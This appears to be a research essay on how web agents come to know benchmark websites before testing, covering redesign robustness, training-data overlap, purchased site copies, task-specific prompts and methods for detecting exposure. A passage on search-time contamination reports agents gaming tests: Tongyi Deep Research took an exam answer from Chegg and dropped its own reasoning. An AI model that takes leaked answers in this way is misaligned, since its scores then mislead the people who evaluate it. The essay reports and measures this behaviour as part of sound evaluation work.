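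Ishmam and Marino used a museum of web design to identify typical eras for the six versions of their encyclopedia, news site and shop, then recreated pages from Internet Archive snapshots. Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web. They have search boxes at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents, but their underlying code is simple. Versions 3 and 4 have navigation bars and a more regular layout. Version 5, the modern design, has pop-up advertisements and icons in place of labelled buttons. Version 6 of the encyclopedia and news site has a clean, minimal design, while version 6 of the shop reuses the interface of an older research benchmark.

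Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals by hand. Each goal has the same answer in all six versions, for a total of 1,386 tasks. Some goals need more than one of the sites. A program checks the final result, and its verdicts matched a GPT-5.1 judge's on 99.87% of the trajectories used for training. People completed 97.1% of the tasks and scored the same on every version, so none of the designs is inherently unusable.

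The researchers set aside 128 of the goals for training and kept the other 103 for testing. Because recording human demonstrations on six versions of the site would have been slow, they had a planning model draft a plan for each training goal, and people corrected the plans using only one version. A stronger "teacher" agent then followed the corrected plans on all six versions and succeeded on 757 of the 768 training tasks. The smaller models learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its clicks.

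The table shows the share of test goals that one of these models, Qwen-3 4B, completed on each version using the accessibility tree. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training data | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
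| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 alone made the model slightly better on version 1 and much worse on version 5, where its score fell to about half that of the untrained model. The trained model's score drops steadily from version 1 to version 5 as the interface becomes less like the one it trained on. Ishmam and Marino conclude that failure depends on how much the interface changes, not just on whether it changes. The model's higher score on version 6 than on version 5 fits this conclusion, because version 6 is plainer even though it is numbered last.

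The decline is less steady for the other two models trained this way. Llama-3.1 8B, trained on version 1, scored 18.1, 15.9, 12.0, 17.8 and 7.1% on versions 1 to 5, so it nearly recovered on version 4. Llama and both the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen-3 4B did worst on version 5, the largest change. TimeWarp has no numerical measure of how far apart two versions are, so "distance" here means the order of the eras plus a judgement about how the pages look.

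Training Qwen-3 4B on versions 1 to 5 raised its score on version 6, which it had not seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. That is close to its average of 31.2% on the five training versions, but version 6 was also the easiest for the untrained model. Training added an average of 11.4 points on versions 1 to 5 and 6.7 points on version 6, so a little over half of the benefit carried over.

Some of this gain may come from extra practice rather than variety. The five-version model trained on about five times as many trajectories as a single-version model, and Ishmam and Marino found that their method improves roughly in proportion to the amount of training data. A comparison with equal numbers of trajectories would separate the two effects. The result also depends on the model. After training on the other five versions, the reasoning version of Qwen-3 4B scored 27.9% on version 6, slightly below its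 29.5% without training, while Llama-3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 26.2%.

An agent can also get worse at a site it saw early in training. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, performance on version 6 fell.

### Text, pictures and the size of a change

How much a redesign matters depends on what the agent receives as input. Ishmam and Marino gave the same model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, either the page's accessibility tree, which is text, or a screenshot with numbered boxes, and did no training. Across the six versions, its success rate ranged from 19.4% to 27.5% with the accessibility tree and from 2.6% to 21.4% with the screenshot. They attribute the difference to a website's look changing more between eras than its underlying code does.

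With text input, the model did worst on version 5, which has the most cluttered code. With marked screenshots, it did worst on version 1, which has simple code but a search box that is hard for people to find. So the same redesign can be a large change for one agent and a small one for another.

The contrast between text and pictures is clearest in the Qwen models. For Google's Gemma-3 12B, the gap between the best and worst versions was nearly the same with the accessibility tree (6.5 points), raw HTML (7.2) and numbered screenshots (7.4). The gap was only 2.6 points with plain screenshots, but the model completed just 8.8% of tasks that way, so the small gap may reflect low scores rather than robustness.

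### Reporting how new a website is

These results show no natural dividing line between old and new websites. A test site can resemble the training sites in some ways and not others. The table lists common cases for a test on a shopping site, from most to least familiar.

| Test case | Address | Brand | Software | Page design | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task on a training site | same | same | same | same | same |
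| Training site after a redesign | same | same | same or changed | changed | same |
| Another country's version of a training site | new | same | usually same | similar | same |
| Another shop on the same platform | new | new | same | similar | same |
| Competitor with its own software | new | new | new | new | same |
| Site in a subject area absent from training | new | new | usually new | new | new |

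The order of the rows is a rough guess. Mind2Web's results suggest that a new subject adds little difficulty if the site is already new to the agent, and TimeWarp's suggest that a redesign can hurt performance more than one might expect when the address stays the same. A completely redesigned site may well be harder for an agent than a different shop on a platform it knows.

A tester can fill in such a row for each test site and report the success rate separately for each kind, next to the same model's score before training. The row should also record how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks, because a request on a new site can be a near-copy of one from training. If the tester can't identify a site's software, the entry should be "unknown", as with the exposure channels.

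Whether to include shops on a familiar platform in the test depends on which websites the score should describe. Many of the small shops that might install an agent run on familiar platforms, so excluding those would make the predicted performance for such shops too low. A test of whether the agent can work out an unfamiliar interface should exclude shops on familiar platforms, along with any country versions and close copies of familiar sites.

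## How does a model come to know the test websites beforehand?

Before a test starts, a model may know facts published on a website, such as a hotel's cancellation policy. It may know the site's layout, meaning which pages exist, what their addresses look like and where the controls are. It may also know procedures, such as the order of clicks from the home page to a refundable room. Developers and researchers have documented the main ways an agent gets this knowledge, from pretraining to searches during the test.

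### Text from the web

Pretraining mostly supplies facts, sometimes enough to answer most of a test's questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that answers questions by searching the web and reading what it finds, on six sets of medical questions. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it got 91.3% right with search and 89.0% without. The underlying language model, before it was trained to do research, got 83.6%. A high score on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that an agent searches well. On the harder MedXpertQA, search raised the score from 28.5% to 40.6%, so that test depends much more on what the agent finds.

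Web agents have the same problem when a task asks for a fact. An agent sent to an encyclopedia for a scientist's birth year may already know the year and open the article only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this problem in search agents.

Web text also contains information about a site's layout and procedures. Forum posts and documentation are full of links, which show how a site builds its addresses. MolmoWeb and many other agents can open an address directly, so a model that has seen thousands of GitHub links might write the address of a filtered search page and skip the search form. Help articles describe procedures ("open Settings, then Billing"), though the agent still has to find the button, and the article may describe an older design.

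It is hard to say how much seeing a site in pretraining adds to a web agent's score, because developers rarely publish their pretraining text and the popular sites used in benchmarks usually appear in it.

### Training tasks modelled on the test

Models learn procedures more directly from trajectories, and MolmoWeb is the best-documented case because its developers published their method. Gupta and colleagues gave a language model a website and all the tasks for that site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, and asked it for similar tasks that were "not simply paraphrases". Crowdworkers then recorded themselves doing such tasks. For the Gemini agent's trajectories, the team wrote WebVoyager-like tasks in the same way. For Online-Mind2Web, they sometimes moved the task to another site in the same category, such as a different shop. They also wrote task templates by hand, mainly for WebVoyager's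 websites.

Their reason was that tasks invented by the researchers reflect their own biases, which probably differ from those of the benchmark writers. But the rule against paraphrases requires only the wording to differ, so it still allows tasks with nearly the same steps, like the flight searches that Verma and colleagues found in Mind2Web.

The model also learns layout and facts from other parts of the training data. The team's software explored 500 popular websites from their home pages, following links up to four levels deep, and then replayed the routes by scrolling and clicking. A language model wrote an instruction for each route. The team also generated 2.2 million questions about screenshots from 395 websites. Just over half are about text on the page, and about a quarter are about what a user can do there, such as where to find financial news.

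The benchmarks influenced training in two further ways. Gupta and colleagues kept only the synthetic trajectories that WebVoyager's judge accepted, and the same judge later scored the agent on WebVoyager. They also chose the proportions of their training data by comparing scores on the evaluation benchmarks, which is a form of tuning on the test set.

One might expect this to help most on the two benchmarks whose tasks served as examples. The table compares the percentage of tasks completed by the 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb and by Fara-7B, an earlier agent of similar size with public weights.

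| Benchmark | Its tasks served as models for training tasks | Fara-7B | MolmoWeb | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | yes | 73.5 | 78.2 | 4.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | yes | 34.1 | 35.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepShop (shopping tasks) | no | 26.2 | 42.3 | 16.1 |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | no | 38.4 | 49.5 | 11.1 |

MolmoWeb's lead is much larger on the other two benchmarks, which is weak evidence against the idea that its success comes mainly from training on test tasks. The evidence is weak because Fara's training data are not public, so Fara may also have trained on WebVoyager's sites, and because the two WebTailBench scores may come from different judges. Retraining MolmoWeb without the benchmark websites would be a cleaner test. The published experiments vary the amount of data and compare human and synthetic trajectories, but none excludes those websites.

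Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2 on 2 December 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, the agent first learned from demonstrations and then practised on live websites, with a model judging each attempt. This practice raised the success rate of the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web.

The announcement describes the new training tasks as covering "a wider range of publicly accessible websites", to show the model unfamiliar interfaces. That description leaves open whether the training websites include any of Online-Mind2Web's 136 sites. Training on more websites should make an agent more general, but it also makes overlap with a test more likely unless somebody removes the test sites. If the agent did train on some of them, the 10.5-point gain reflects both general skill and practice on the test sites. Ai2 released the training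 data, so outsiders can compare the two lists of websites.

### Ten thousand tasks on one site

The number of training tasks on a website matters, not only whether there are any. Developers often begin with a few sites. According to Ai2's *molmo learns to point and act*, the first goal for MolmoWeb was an agent that worked on 20 websites, with 5 to 10 templated tasks on each.

The most concentrated public example is PAE-WebVoyager, one of ten sources that Bai and colleagues merged to make WebGym. It contains 128,499 synthetic tasks on 13 websites, or nearly 10,000 per site, compared with about 43 per site in the WebVoyager benchmark. Another of the ten sources, InSTA-v3, has 146,441 tasks on 146,348 websites, or about one per site.

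The merged training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, and the 20 largest sites hold about half of the tasks. If a developer drew 20,000 practice tasks from it at random, about 500 would come from each of those 20 sites, and more than nine in ten of the other sites would get none. Bai and colleagues chose this balance because, they argue, reinforcement learning needs repetition, which the large sites provide, while the many small sites add variety.

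They also tested their agent on websites that they had removed from training, so the concentration doesn't undermine their own result. But a team that trains on the set and then reports a WebVoyager score is testing its agent on sites it may have visited hundreds of times. With 10,000 synthetic tasks per site, some probably closely resemble the benchmark's 43 tasks for the same site.

WebGym also includes tasks from benchmarks such as Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop. Bai and colleagues did not hold out any whole benchmark, because benchmarks share so many websites that doing so would not separate training from testing. They also had a language model break complex tasks into simpler ones, so that one task about finding a concert by a Chopin Competition prizewinner becomes five. An agent trained on WebGym may therefore have practised a benchmark's tasks both whole and in pieces.

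### Copies of real websites

AI developers also pay for copies of websites to train their agents on. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) relayed a New York Times report on the practice. In the industry analysis *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell various training environments. Some of these companies hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds for its ChatGPT Agent. Other vendors imitate Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Discord.

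Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and environment companies. They take the $20,000 figure from Kourabi and Patel's firm, so it isn't an independent estimate. But one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. Tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, and one copied application can support hundreds of them. At those prices, 200 tasks would cost $40,000 to $400,000, more than the typical copy they run on.

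Vendors charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights to a copied website, so the same copy can reach several developers. Most buyers want copies for reinforcement learning, but some commission them as benchmarks. Successful attempts on a copy can also become demonstrations for later training. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse the copies for future models and feed records of old runs back into training. An agent may therefore have learned from a copied website that its developer last used for an earlier model.

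Practice on a copy counts as exposure to the original because the copy has the same layout and needs the same procedures. An agent that has ordered a hundred meals on an imitation of Uber Eats has learned where the delivery address goes and when the tip screen appears. Kourabi and Patel say the agent practises on the copy so that it works reliably on the real site. Buying the copy would make little sense if the practice didn't transfer. Chae and colleagues' experiment with cloned WebArena sites, described earlier, also suggests that it does.

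The agent doesn't learn the site's current facts from a copy, since the copy's restaurants and prices may be invented. It also learns less from poor copies, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many clones are buggy and useless.

Site owners may help expose a model to their sites. Barber and Denain list partnerships between AI developers and software companies, including OpenAI's with Shopify, and think such partners probably often help create environments or tasks. An agent that practised on Shopify's checkout would already be familiar with the checkout of many shops whose names never appear in its training data. Google owns Docs, Drive and Maps, so it doesn't need to copy them to train agents on them.

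### Practice sites built around a benchmark's skills

Some practice sites copy no particular website. For Weblica, Kar and colleagues had a coding model build about 2,800 websites for practising skills taken from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. They first had an agent attempt the benchmark's tasks. A second model, GPT-5.2, looked at screenshots of successful and failed attempts and listed the skills involved, such as switching tabs or opening a dropdown menu. The team sorted the resulting 19,721 detailed skills into 144 groups. The coding model then built sites around these skills, giving each site one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles.

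The resulting sites contain none of the benchmark's pages, and the method doesn't reuse its tasks. But before the test, the agent practises the skills that the benchmark requires, in roughly the same proportions, because the team built the largest batch of sites from the list of skills in order of frequency.

Judging by the scores, this mattered little. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web by 10.6 points, from 28.6% to 39.2%. The rate also rose by 10.1 points on DeepShop and 11.7 points on WebTailBench, though the list of skills came from neither benchmark. If the list had favored Online-Mind2Web, the gain there should have been larger than the others. The three benchmarks may need similar skills, in which case a list from any of them would have worked.

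Kar and colleagues drew Weblica's recorded websites from the InSTA-v3 tasks. Because that pool has about 146,000 websites, Weblica likely includes some of Online-Mind2Web's 136 popular sites, unless the team filtered them out.

A model can also be exposed to test websites through training material reused from an earlier project. *MintAct* (2026) describes a later agent that practises on 10,000 tasks from Weblica's generated sites. Readers must check the Weblica paper to learn whether Online-Mind2Web influenced this agent's training.

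### Instructions written for the test sites

An agent can also receive procedures through its harness, with no change to the model's weights. Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023), in *SteP*, wrote 14 prompts, which they call policies, for WebArena. They grouped the benchmark's task types by similar steps, such as searching orders or listing products, and wrote instructions and examples for each policy. The model can switch between policies as it works. To find every commit by one user, for example, a list-searching policy goes through the code repositories and calls itself to search the commits in each one.

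The method completed 33.5% of tasks, against 14.9% for the best earlier agent. On the forum site, success rose from 11% to 59%. The gain has at least two sources, because the team changed both the guidance given to the model and how the harness organised it. When they put the instructions and examples from all 14 policies into one prompt, capped at 8,000 tokens, the agent completed 23% of tasks. This suggests that about 8 points of the 18.6-point gain came from the written guidance and about 10 from dividing it into separate policies.

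Some of the 8 points may come from the newer model, since the earlier agent ran on GPT-4 and SteP on GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the 10 points may depend on knowing what the test would ask, because the policies were divided according to the test's own task types. An agent would have no policies written for a new website, though some of the general ones might fit.

Exposure through prompts is easy to find and undo, because anyone with the harness can read the prompts and delete them. A developer cannot as easily remove one website from a model's weights.

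### Answers found during the test

The last route is contamination during the test, when an agent finds the benchmark's answers elsewhere on the web and can succeed without doing the task. Learning from the test website itself during a scored attempt does not count as exposure, as defined earlier. Wang and colleagues credit Han and colleagues (2025) with the first formal account of contamination during the test, which they call search-time contamination.

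An agent's exposure to test material through web search can be divided into three levels of severity. In the mildest, a search returns links to the benchmark, such as its page on a data-sharing site. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or the passage it is based on, but not the answer. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer. In one recorded case, Tongyi Deep Research found the answer to an exam question on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and gave that answer.

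The problem was worst on MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, where the agent came across the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation in scores at up to 4%, which is smaller than these figures might suggest. On MedMCQA, the agent got 97.5% right when it had found the answer and 84.4% right when it had only seen links to the benchmark. If all 507 questions gained those 13 points, the overall score would rise by only about 3 points, because the agent would have answered most of them correctly anyway. This assumes that leaked questions are about as hard as the rest. A leak can raise accuracy more on difficult questions, but it is also rarer. On MedXpertQA, the agent found the answers to only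 23 of 2,450 questions.

These agents answer questions, while web agents often have to act on a site, so the results apply only partly to web agents. A leaked answer would help most on WebVoyager tasks with a fixed answer and less on Online-Mind2Web, whose judge does not rely on the agent's final answer.

Using a search engine may be a more common shortcut for web agents. Kar and colleagues note that up to 51% of WebVoyager tasks can be solved this way. An agent that gets a recipe's cooking time from a search result has found real information without any data leakage, but its success is not evidence that it can use the recipe site.

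Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments, publishing their search records and restricting access to the benchmark. Isolation is simple for self-hosted sites such as WebArena's. On the live web, testers can block known copies of the benchmark but can't be sure they have found them all.

### When is this a measurement error?

Most of this is sensible product development. People use DoorDash and Gmail, so an agent should be good at them, and practising on those sites is a reasonable way to achieve that. The score is also valid if it is reported as performance on the sites where the agent practised.

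Suppose 70% of requests to an agent involve websites it has practised on, where it completes 60% of tasks, and it completes 30% of tasks elsewhere. Its overall completion rate is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. A benchmark made up only of practised sites would give 60%. That figure is correct for someone ordering dinner on one of those sites, but it is too high for users overall, and it is twice the true rate for a small hotel owner who wants to know whether the agent can handle the hotel's booking page, which it has not practised on.

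The developer's reason for choosing the sites also matters. If an agent practises on the 500 most popular websites and a benchmark happens to include 15 of them, the score on those 15 should be a fair guide to the other 485. If the developer picked the 15 because they were in the benchmark, the score doesn't describe performance on popular websites in general. MolmoWeb's tasks came from sites chosen in both ways, and the two effects can't be separated in its WebVoyager score.

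Prior exposure to the test websites most easily distorts comparisons between training methods. If one agent has practised on those websites and another hasn't, the first may score higher even if its training method is worse. Its developer may have done nothing unreasonable, but the experiment no longer shows which method better teaches an agent to use websites in general.

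## How can earlier exposure to a website be detected?

How well a tester can detect earlier exposure depends on what the tester has access to. A tester who has the training data can search it for the test websites, while one who has only the finished model has to infer exposure from what the model gets right. If the tester can also change the website, they can check whether the agent still acts as if the old version were there.

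### Searching the training data

An overlap audit compares the websites in the training data with those in the test. The procedure proposed below combines known techniques. A made-up example uses five test sites: `amazon.com`, `booking.com`, `google.com/maps`, `allrecipes.com` and `coursera.org`.

The tester starts by collecting every address visited in the training trajectories, not just the starting pages. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited WebVoyager's 643 tasks and found that nothing in the benchmark makes an agent stay on its starting site. An agent that starts on Allrecipes can find its lasagna recipe elsewhere, and training trajectories can leave their starting sites in the same way.

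| Address in the training data | After normalising | After merging and checking for copies | Matching test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| `www.amazon.in/s?k=kettle` | `amazon.in` | Amazon | `amazon.com` |
| `m.booking.com/searchresults?ss=Rome` | `m.booking.com` | Booking | `booking.com` |
| `www.google.com/travel/flights` | `google.com/travel/flights` | Google Flights | none |
| `recipes-env.local/lasagna` | `recipes-env.local` | copy of Allrecipes | `allrecipes.com` |

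Normalising removes the parts of an address that vary between visits, such as search terms, but keeps enough of the path to tell Google Flights from Google Maps. Merging then groups the mobile and country versions of a site. For a large company, the tester needs a list of the addresses the company owns. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) built such lists for 36 brands by looking up who had registered each address, searching security-certificate records and trying each brand's name with 293 common endings.

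A language model can't do this work from memory. Mashood and Nabeel tested four models, which recognised at most 26% of a brand's real addresses without tools. With access to registration records, the models recognised 67% to 80%, so a person should still check the result.

The address `recipes-env.local` does not show that the site imitates Allrecipes, so the tester has to learn this from the developer's records or by comparing the two sites' pages.

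If the tester had compared only domain names, the audit would have found one match, between two different Google products. It would have missed Amazon, Booking and Allrecipes, which the full procedure marks as exposed.

For those three sites, the tester then compares the wording of the training and test tasks. Suppose a training task is "find a hotel with a pool in Rome from 2 to 5 May" and a test task is "find a hotel with free WiFi in Bali from 1 to 4 January". The tasks share 7 of the 18 distinct words they contain between them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.39. Replacing the places and dates with placeholders raises it to 0.75 (9 of 12), which better reflects how similar the clicks required for the two tasks are.

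A match proves that the training data contained the site, but not that this raised the score. To measure the effect, a developer would have to retrain the model without the site. If the tester finds no match, the result applies only to the data searched, which is usually just the fine-tuning set. The audit can also miss exposure to a different version of the site. As Akkil and colleagues note, ESPN's layout can vary with the visitor's country, so the records should include where the pages were loaded.

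### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Without the training data, a tester can look for signs that the model has seen a particular text, such as a help page or a test task. Membership inference does this with the probabilities that the model assigns to the text. A simple version computes

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text x and p is the model's probability for each token given those before it. A high score means that the text didn't surprise the model. The tester labels the text "seen" if its score is above a threshold, which the tester sets using texts that the model can't have seen.

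A model can assign high probability to text it never saw in training. Cookie notices and checkout pages, for example, are predictable because thousands of others read almost the same. The tester therefore needs to compare a page with unseen texts that are equally predictable. Pages written after training are a natural choice, but they also differ from older pages in subject and style, so the test may measure a page's age instead of the model's exposure to it. The test also requires token probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold.

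Other methods need only the model's answers or a search engine, and their results can differ widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compared two of them on 513 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, nine from each of its 57 academic and professional subjects.

For the web search, researchers entered the start of each question into a search tool and read the top five results. They flagged a question if the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

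In the behavioural probe, six models received each question with a piece missing. In one version, the model was told which answer option was correct and asked to write a wrong option that had been hidden. In the other, a long word in the question was hidden. A question was flagged if the model reproduced at least half of the words in the hidden option or the exact missing word. On average, 72.5% of questions were flagged.

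The web search measures whether copies of a question are easy to find online. A model may not have trained on a public copy, or may have trained on one that the search missed. The probe measures whether a model can fill in a blank, which a well-informed model can often do without having seen the question, as in "Which hormone from the pancreas lowers blood [blank]?" Reddy and Karmakar compare the results with random guessing from a whole vocabulary, which is far too low a baseline. A better baseline would be the model's results on newly written questions of the same kind.

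DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a scoring problem. It never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, but it met the half-overlap rule on 76.6% of questions, the highest rate of the six models. Reddy and Karmakar read this as a distributed form of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that R1 writes long replies that contain many of the right words. In a separate test, R1 answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which also suggests that its replies were scored incorrectly.

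The 13.8% and 72.5% figures are weak evidence about websites, because an MMLU question is a short, fixed text with one answer, while a website has many pages that change. A web search would find text from nearly every public site, because the site itself is on the web. A model could also pass the behavioural probe without having seen the site, since it can fill in the missing word in "Add to [blank]" even for a shop that opened yesterday.

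### Asking for the answer without the website

A closed-book test gives the model a task without access to the website and grades the answer as usual. If the model answers correctly, its success on the same task with a browser is weak evidence that it can use the site. After reading the WebVoyager tasks, Akkil and colleagues judged that about 15% of them, nearly 100, ask for well-known facts or things that a simple search returns, such as the men's 100-metre world record. An agent may not need the website for these tasks, and a closed-book test would show how many of them a given model can answer without it.

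The most detailed closed-book results come from search agents. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested whether these agents find answers or mostly confirm what they already know. It gave six models without any tools four attempts at each question in four existing benchmarks, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. The models solved 20.4% to 62.0% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long searches, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% from memory.

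In a second experiment, the models could search a collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answer. The average score fell from 26.1% with no tools to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. If the agents had kept their first guesses, they would have done about as well as with no tools. The paper concludes that agents guess from memory, search for support and abandon even a correct guess when they find none.

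The search records fit this account, since more than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved text. But the prompts may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess when uncertain, while the default prompt for the search agents includes one to avoid unsupported speculation. A fairer comparison would use the same instruction in both conditions.

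The paper then introduces LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark on which memory should be of little use. Its 335 questions were written by people, and each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and the researchers filtered out widely reported events. Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence and discarded any question for which they found one. They also discarded any question that at least one of three people could solve within half an hour.

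Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, which suggests the new questions aren't simply harder. Some of the drop may still come from the single search service the agents used, if it covers obscure recent pages poorly.

The rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp, where its score fell by 14 points. The score of Seed 2.0, the leader on BrowseComp, fell by 36 points. A model that looks worse on an older benchmark may therefore be nearly as good at finding new information. A model trained on text from late 2026 may have read the answers to LiveBrowseComp's questions, so testers have to repeat the closed-book test for every new model.

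For web agents, a closed-book test works only on tasks that end in an answer. If the task is to put a kettle in a shopping basket, there is no answer to recall. A correct answer doesn't prove exposure to the test website, because the model could have learned a film's release date, for example, from hundreds of other sites. A model that answers wrongly may still know the site's menus and the usual route through them.

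### Asking about the site before the page loads

A tester can check for that kind of knowledge by asking the model about the website before showing it any pages. Web addresses are the easiest part to check. In an early study, *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave models a few examples of questions paired with web addresses, then asked for addresses for new questions. Nearly 90% of the pages at those addresses contained the correct answer.

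Models give the correct address for some websites more reliably than for others. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) reports a test in which the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. The models suggested 97 domains, of which the right company owned 64 (66%). Results were worse for small banks and credit unions than for global brands. Netcraft sells protection against such errors, but the pattern is what one would expect if models are most accurate about the sites that appear most often in their training text.

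The form of the question also affects the result. When Mashood and Nabeel asked for 50 addresses belonging to a brand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced lists that were 82% correct on average. When they asked whether a given address belonged to the brand, it recognised only 11% of the real ones, because it nearly always answered no. A tester who used only yes-or-no questions would therefore greatly underestimate what the model knew.

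A model's ability to give a website's correct home page address is weak evidence of earlier exposure, since many companies use their name followed by .com. Some companies also buy addresses that resemble their own to keep them from fraudsters, so an address the model invents can turn out to be real. Google owns `google2.com`, for example.

Addresses deeper in a site are harder to guess. They often contain the search words, filters and sort order (*Skim*, 2026). A tester could ask the model for the address of Booking's results for two people in Lisbon on 12 March with free cancellation, then open it and see whether the filters are set. A site's names for its filters are mostly arbitrary, so a correct address would be fairly strong evidence that the model has seen the site's addresses before.

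The same approach could work for menus and procedures. The tester asks the model to list the items in a site's main menu, or to say what to click first to change a delivery address, and compares the answer with the site. A model can get much of this right for a shop it has never seen, so the tester also needs to ask about a matched site that the model can't have seen. If the model names seven of ten menu items on the test site and five of ten on the new one, only the difference of two suggests exposure. A real test would need many sites to show that such a difference wasn't due to chance.

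This test is also a proposal. The closest existing tests show the model a page first. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has 3,483 questions about 292 applications. Some ask the model to put the steps of a task in order, and these come with a screenshot of the application. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), models saw the current page and an action, then chose which of two pages would come next. They were right 54.75% of the time on average, only slightly better than chance. Training can improve this, as *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) found with a model that learned to match predictions with the right next page. A model that does well after seeing the current page may therefore have learned how websites generally behave. Asking before the page loads removes the clues on the page but not that general knowledge, so the matched site is still needed.

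### Changing the website

An altered-site test keeps the task the same but changes the site's labels, layout or facts. If the agent relied on memory of the original, its success rate should fall. But many agents do worse after any change, even on software they have never seen, so a drop alone doesn't show earlier exposure.

For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple applications, including a calendar and a shop, and ran seven agents on 15 easy tasks under eight variations of appearance and content, such as a dark theme, a hard-to-read font and German text. One agent, Kimi-VL-3B, had an average success rate over the tasks that ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version. Because the applications were new, this difference shows the agent's sensitivity to such changes and can't be explained by memory of an original version.

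To separate fragility from memory, the tester needs to make the same kind of change to a matched new site and compare the two drops:

E = (sₒ − sₐ) − (nₒ − nₐ)

Here sₒ and sₐ are the success rates on the original and altered test site, and nₒ and nₐ are the corresponding rates on the new site. Suppose the agent falls from 60% to 42% on the test site and from 40% to 31% on the new one. The drops are 18 and 9 points, so E is 9 points. In relative terms, the agent lost 30% of its successes on the test site and 22.5% on the new one, a smaller gap of 7.5 points. The tester should choose between these measures before running the test.

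A positive E suggests exposure if the two changes are equally disruptive, which is hard to guarantee. If E is zero, the agent may still know the site, because it may recover from the changes by reading the page, or the changes may not have affected the parts it knows.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) has the most closely matched test of altered content. It uses more than 6,000 linked pages generated from facts in Wikidata, a public database, with each page in two versions. One version has the real names, and the other has invented names of the same type, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The links and sentences are otherwise the same. An agent starts on one page and has up to 30 steps to reach another by clicking links.

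When the agents could see only the links, GPT-5-mini and two Kimi models scored about 30 points higher with real names than with invented ones, and the other three models scored about 20 points higher. Letting the agents read the page text narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 48% of its steps with only links and real names, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page. For instance, one model reasoned that a page about Ghent probably linked to pages about Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium.

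The agents had not seen the real-name pages before either, because Gu and colleagues had just generated them. The gap comes from the agents' knowledge of facts about the world, which helped them choose links on an unfamiliar site. An agent can therefore have a large advantage on an encyclopedia or news site it has never seen, and some of its advantage on the real Wikipedia may not come from having read Wikipedia's pages.

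None of these studies altered a familiar website and a matched new one in the same experiment, so the full comparison is still a proposal. A simpler version uses only one site. The tester makes a copy of it and changes one fact everywhere it appears, such as a hotel's cancellation deadline from 48 to 72 hours. An agent that answers "48 hours" did not get the figure from the copy. If the number is unusual enough to rule out a guess, that is strong evidence of memory, though the agent may have learned the fact from a different site. An agent that answers "72 hours" has read the page, but it may have used a memorised route to find it.

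### Memory of content and memory of procedure

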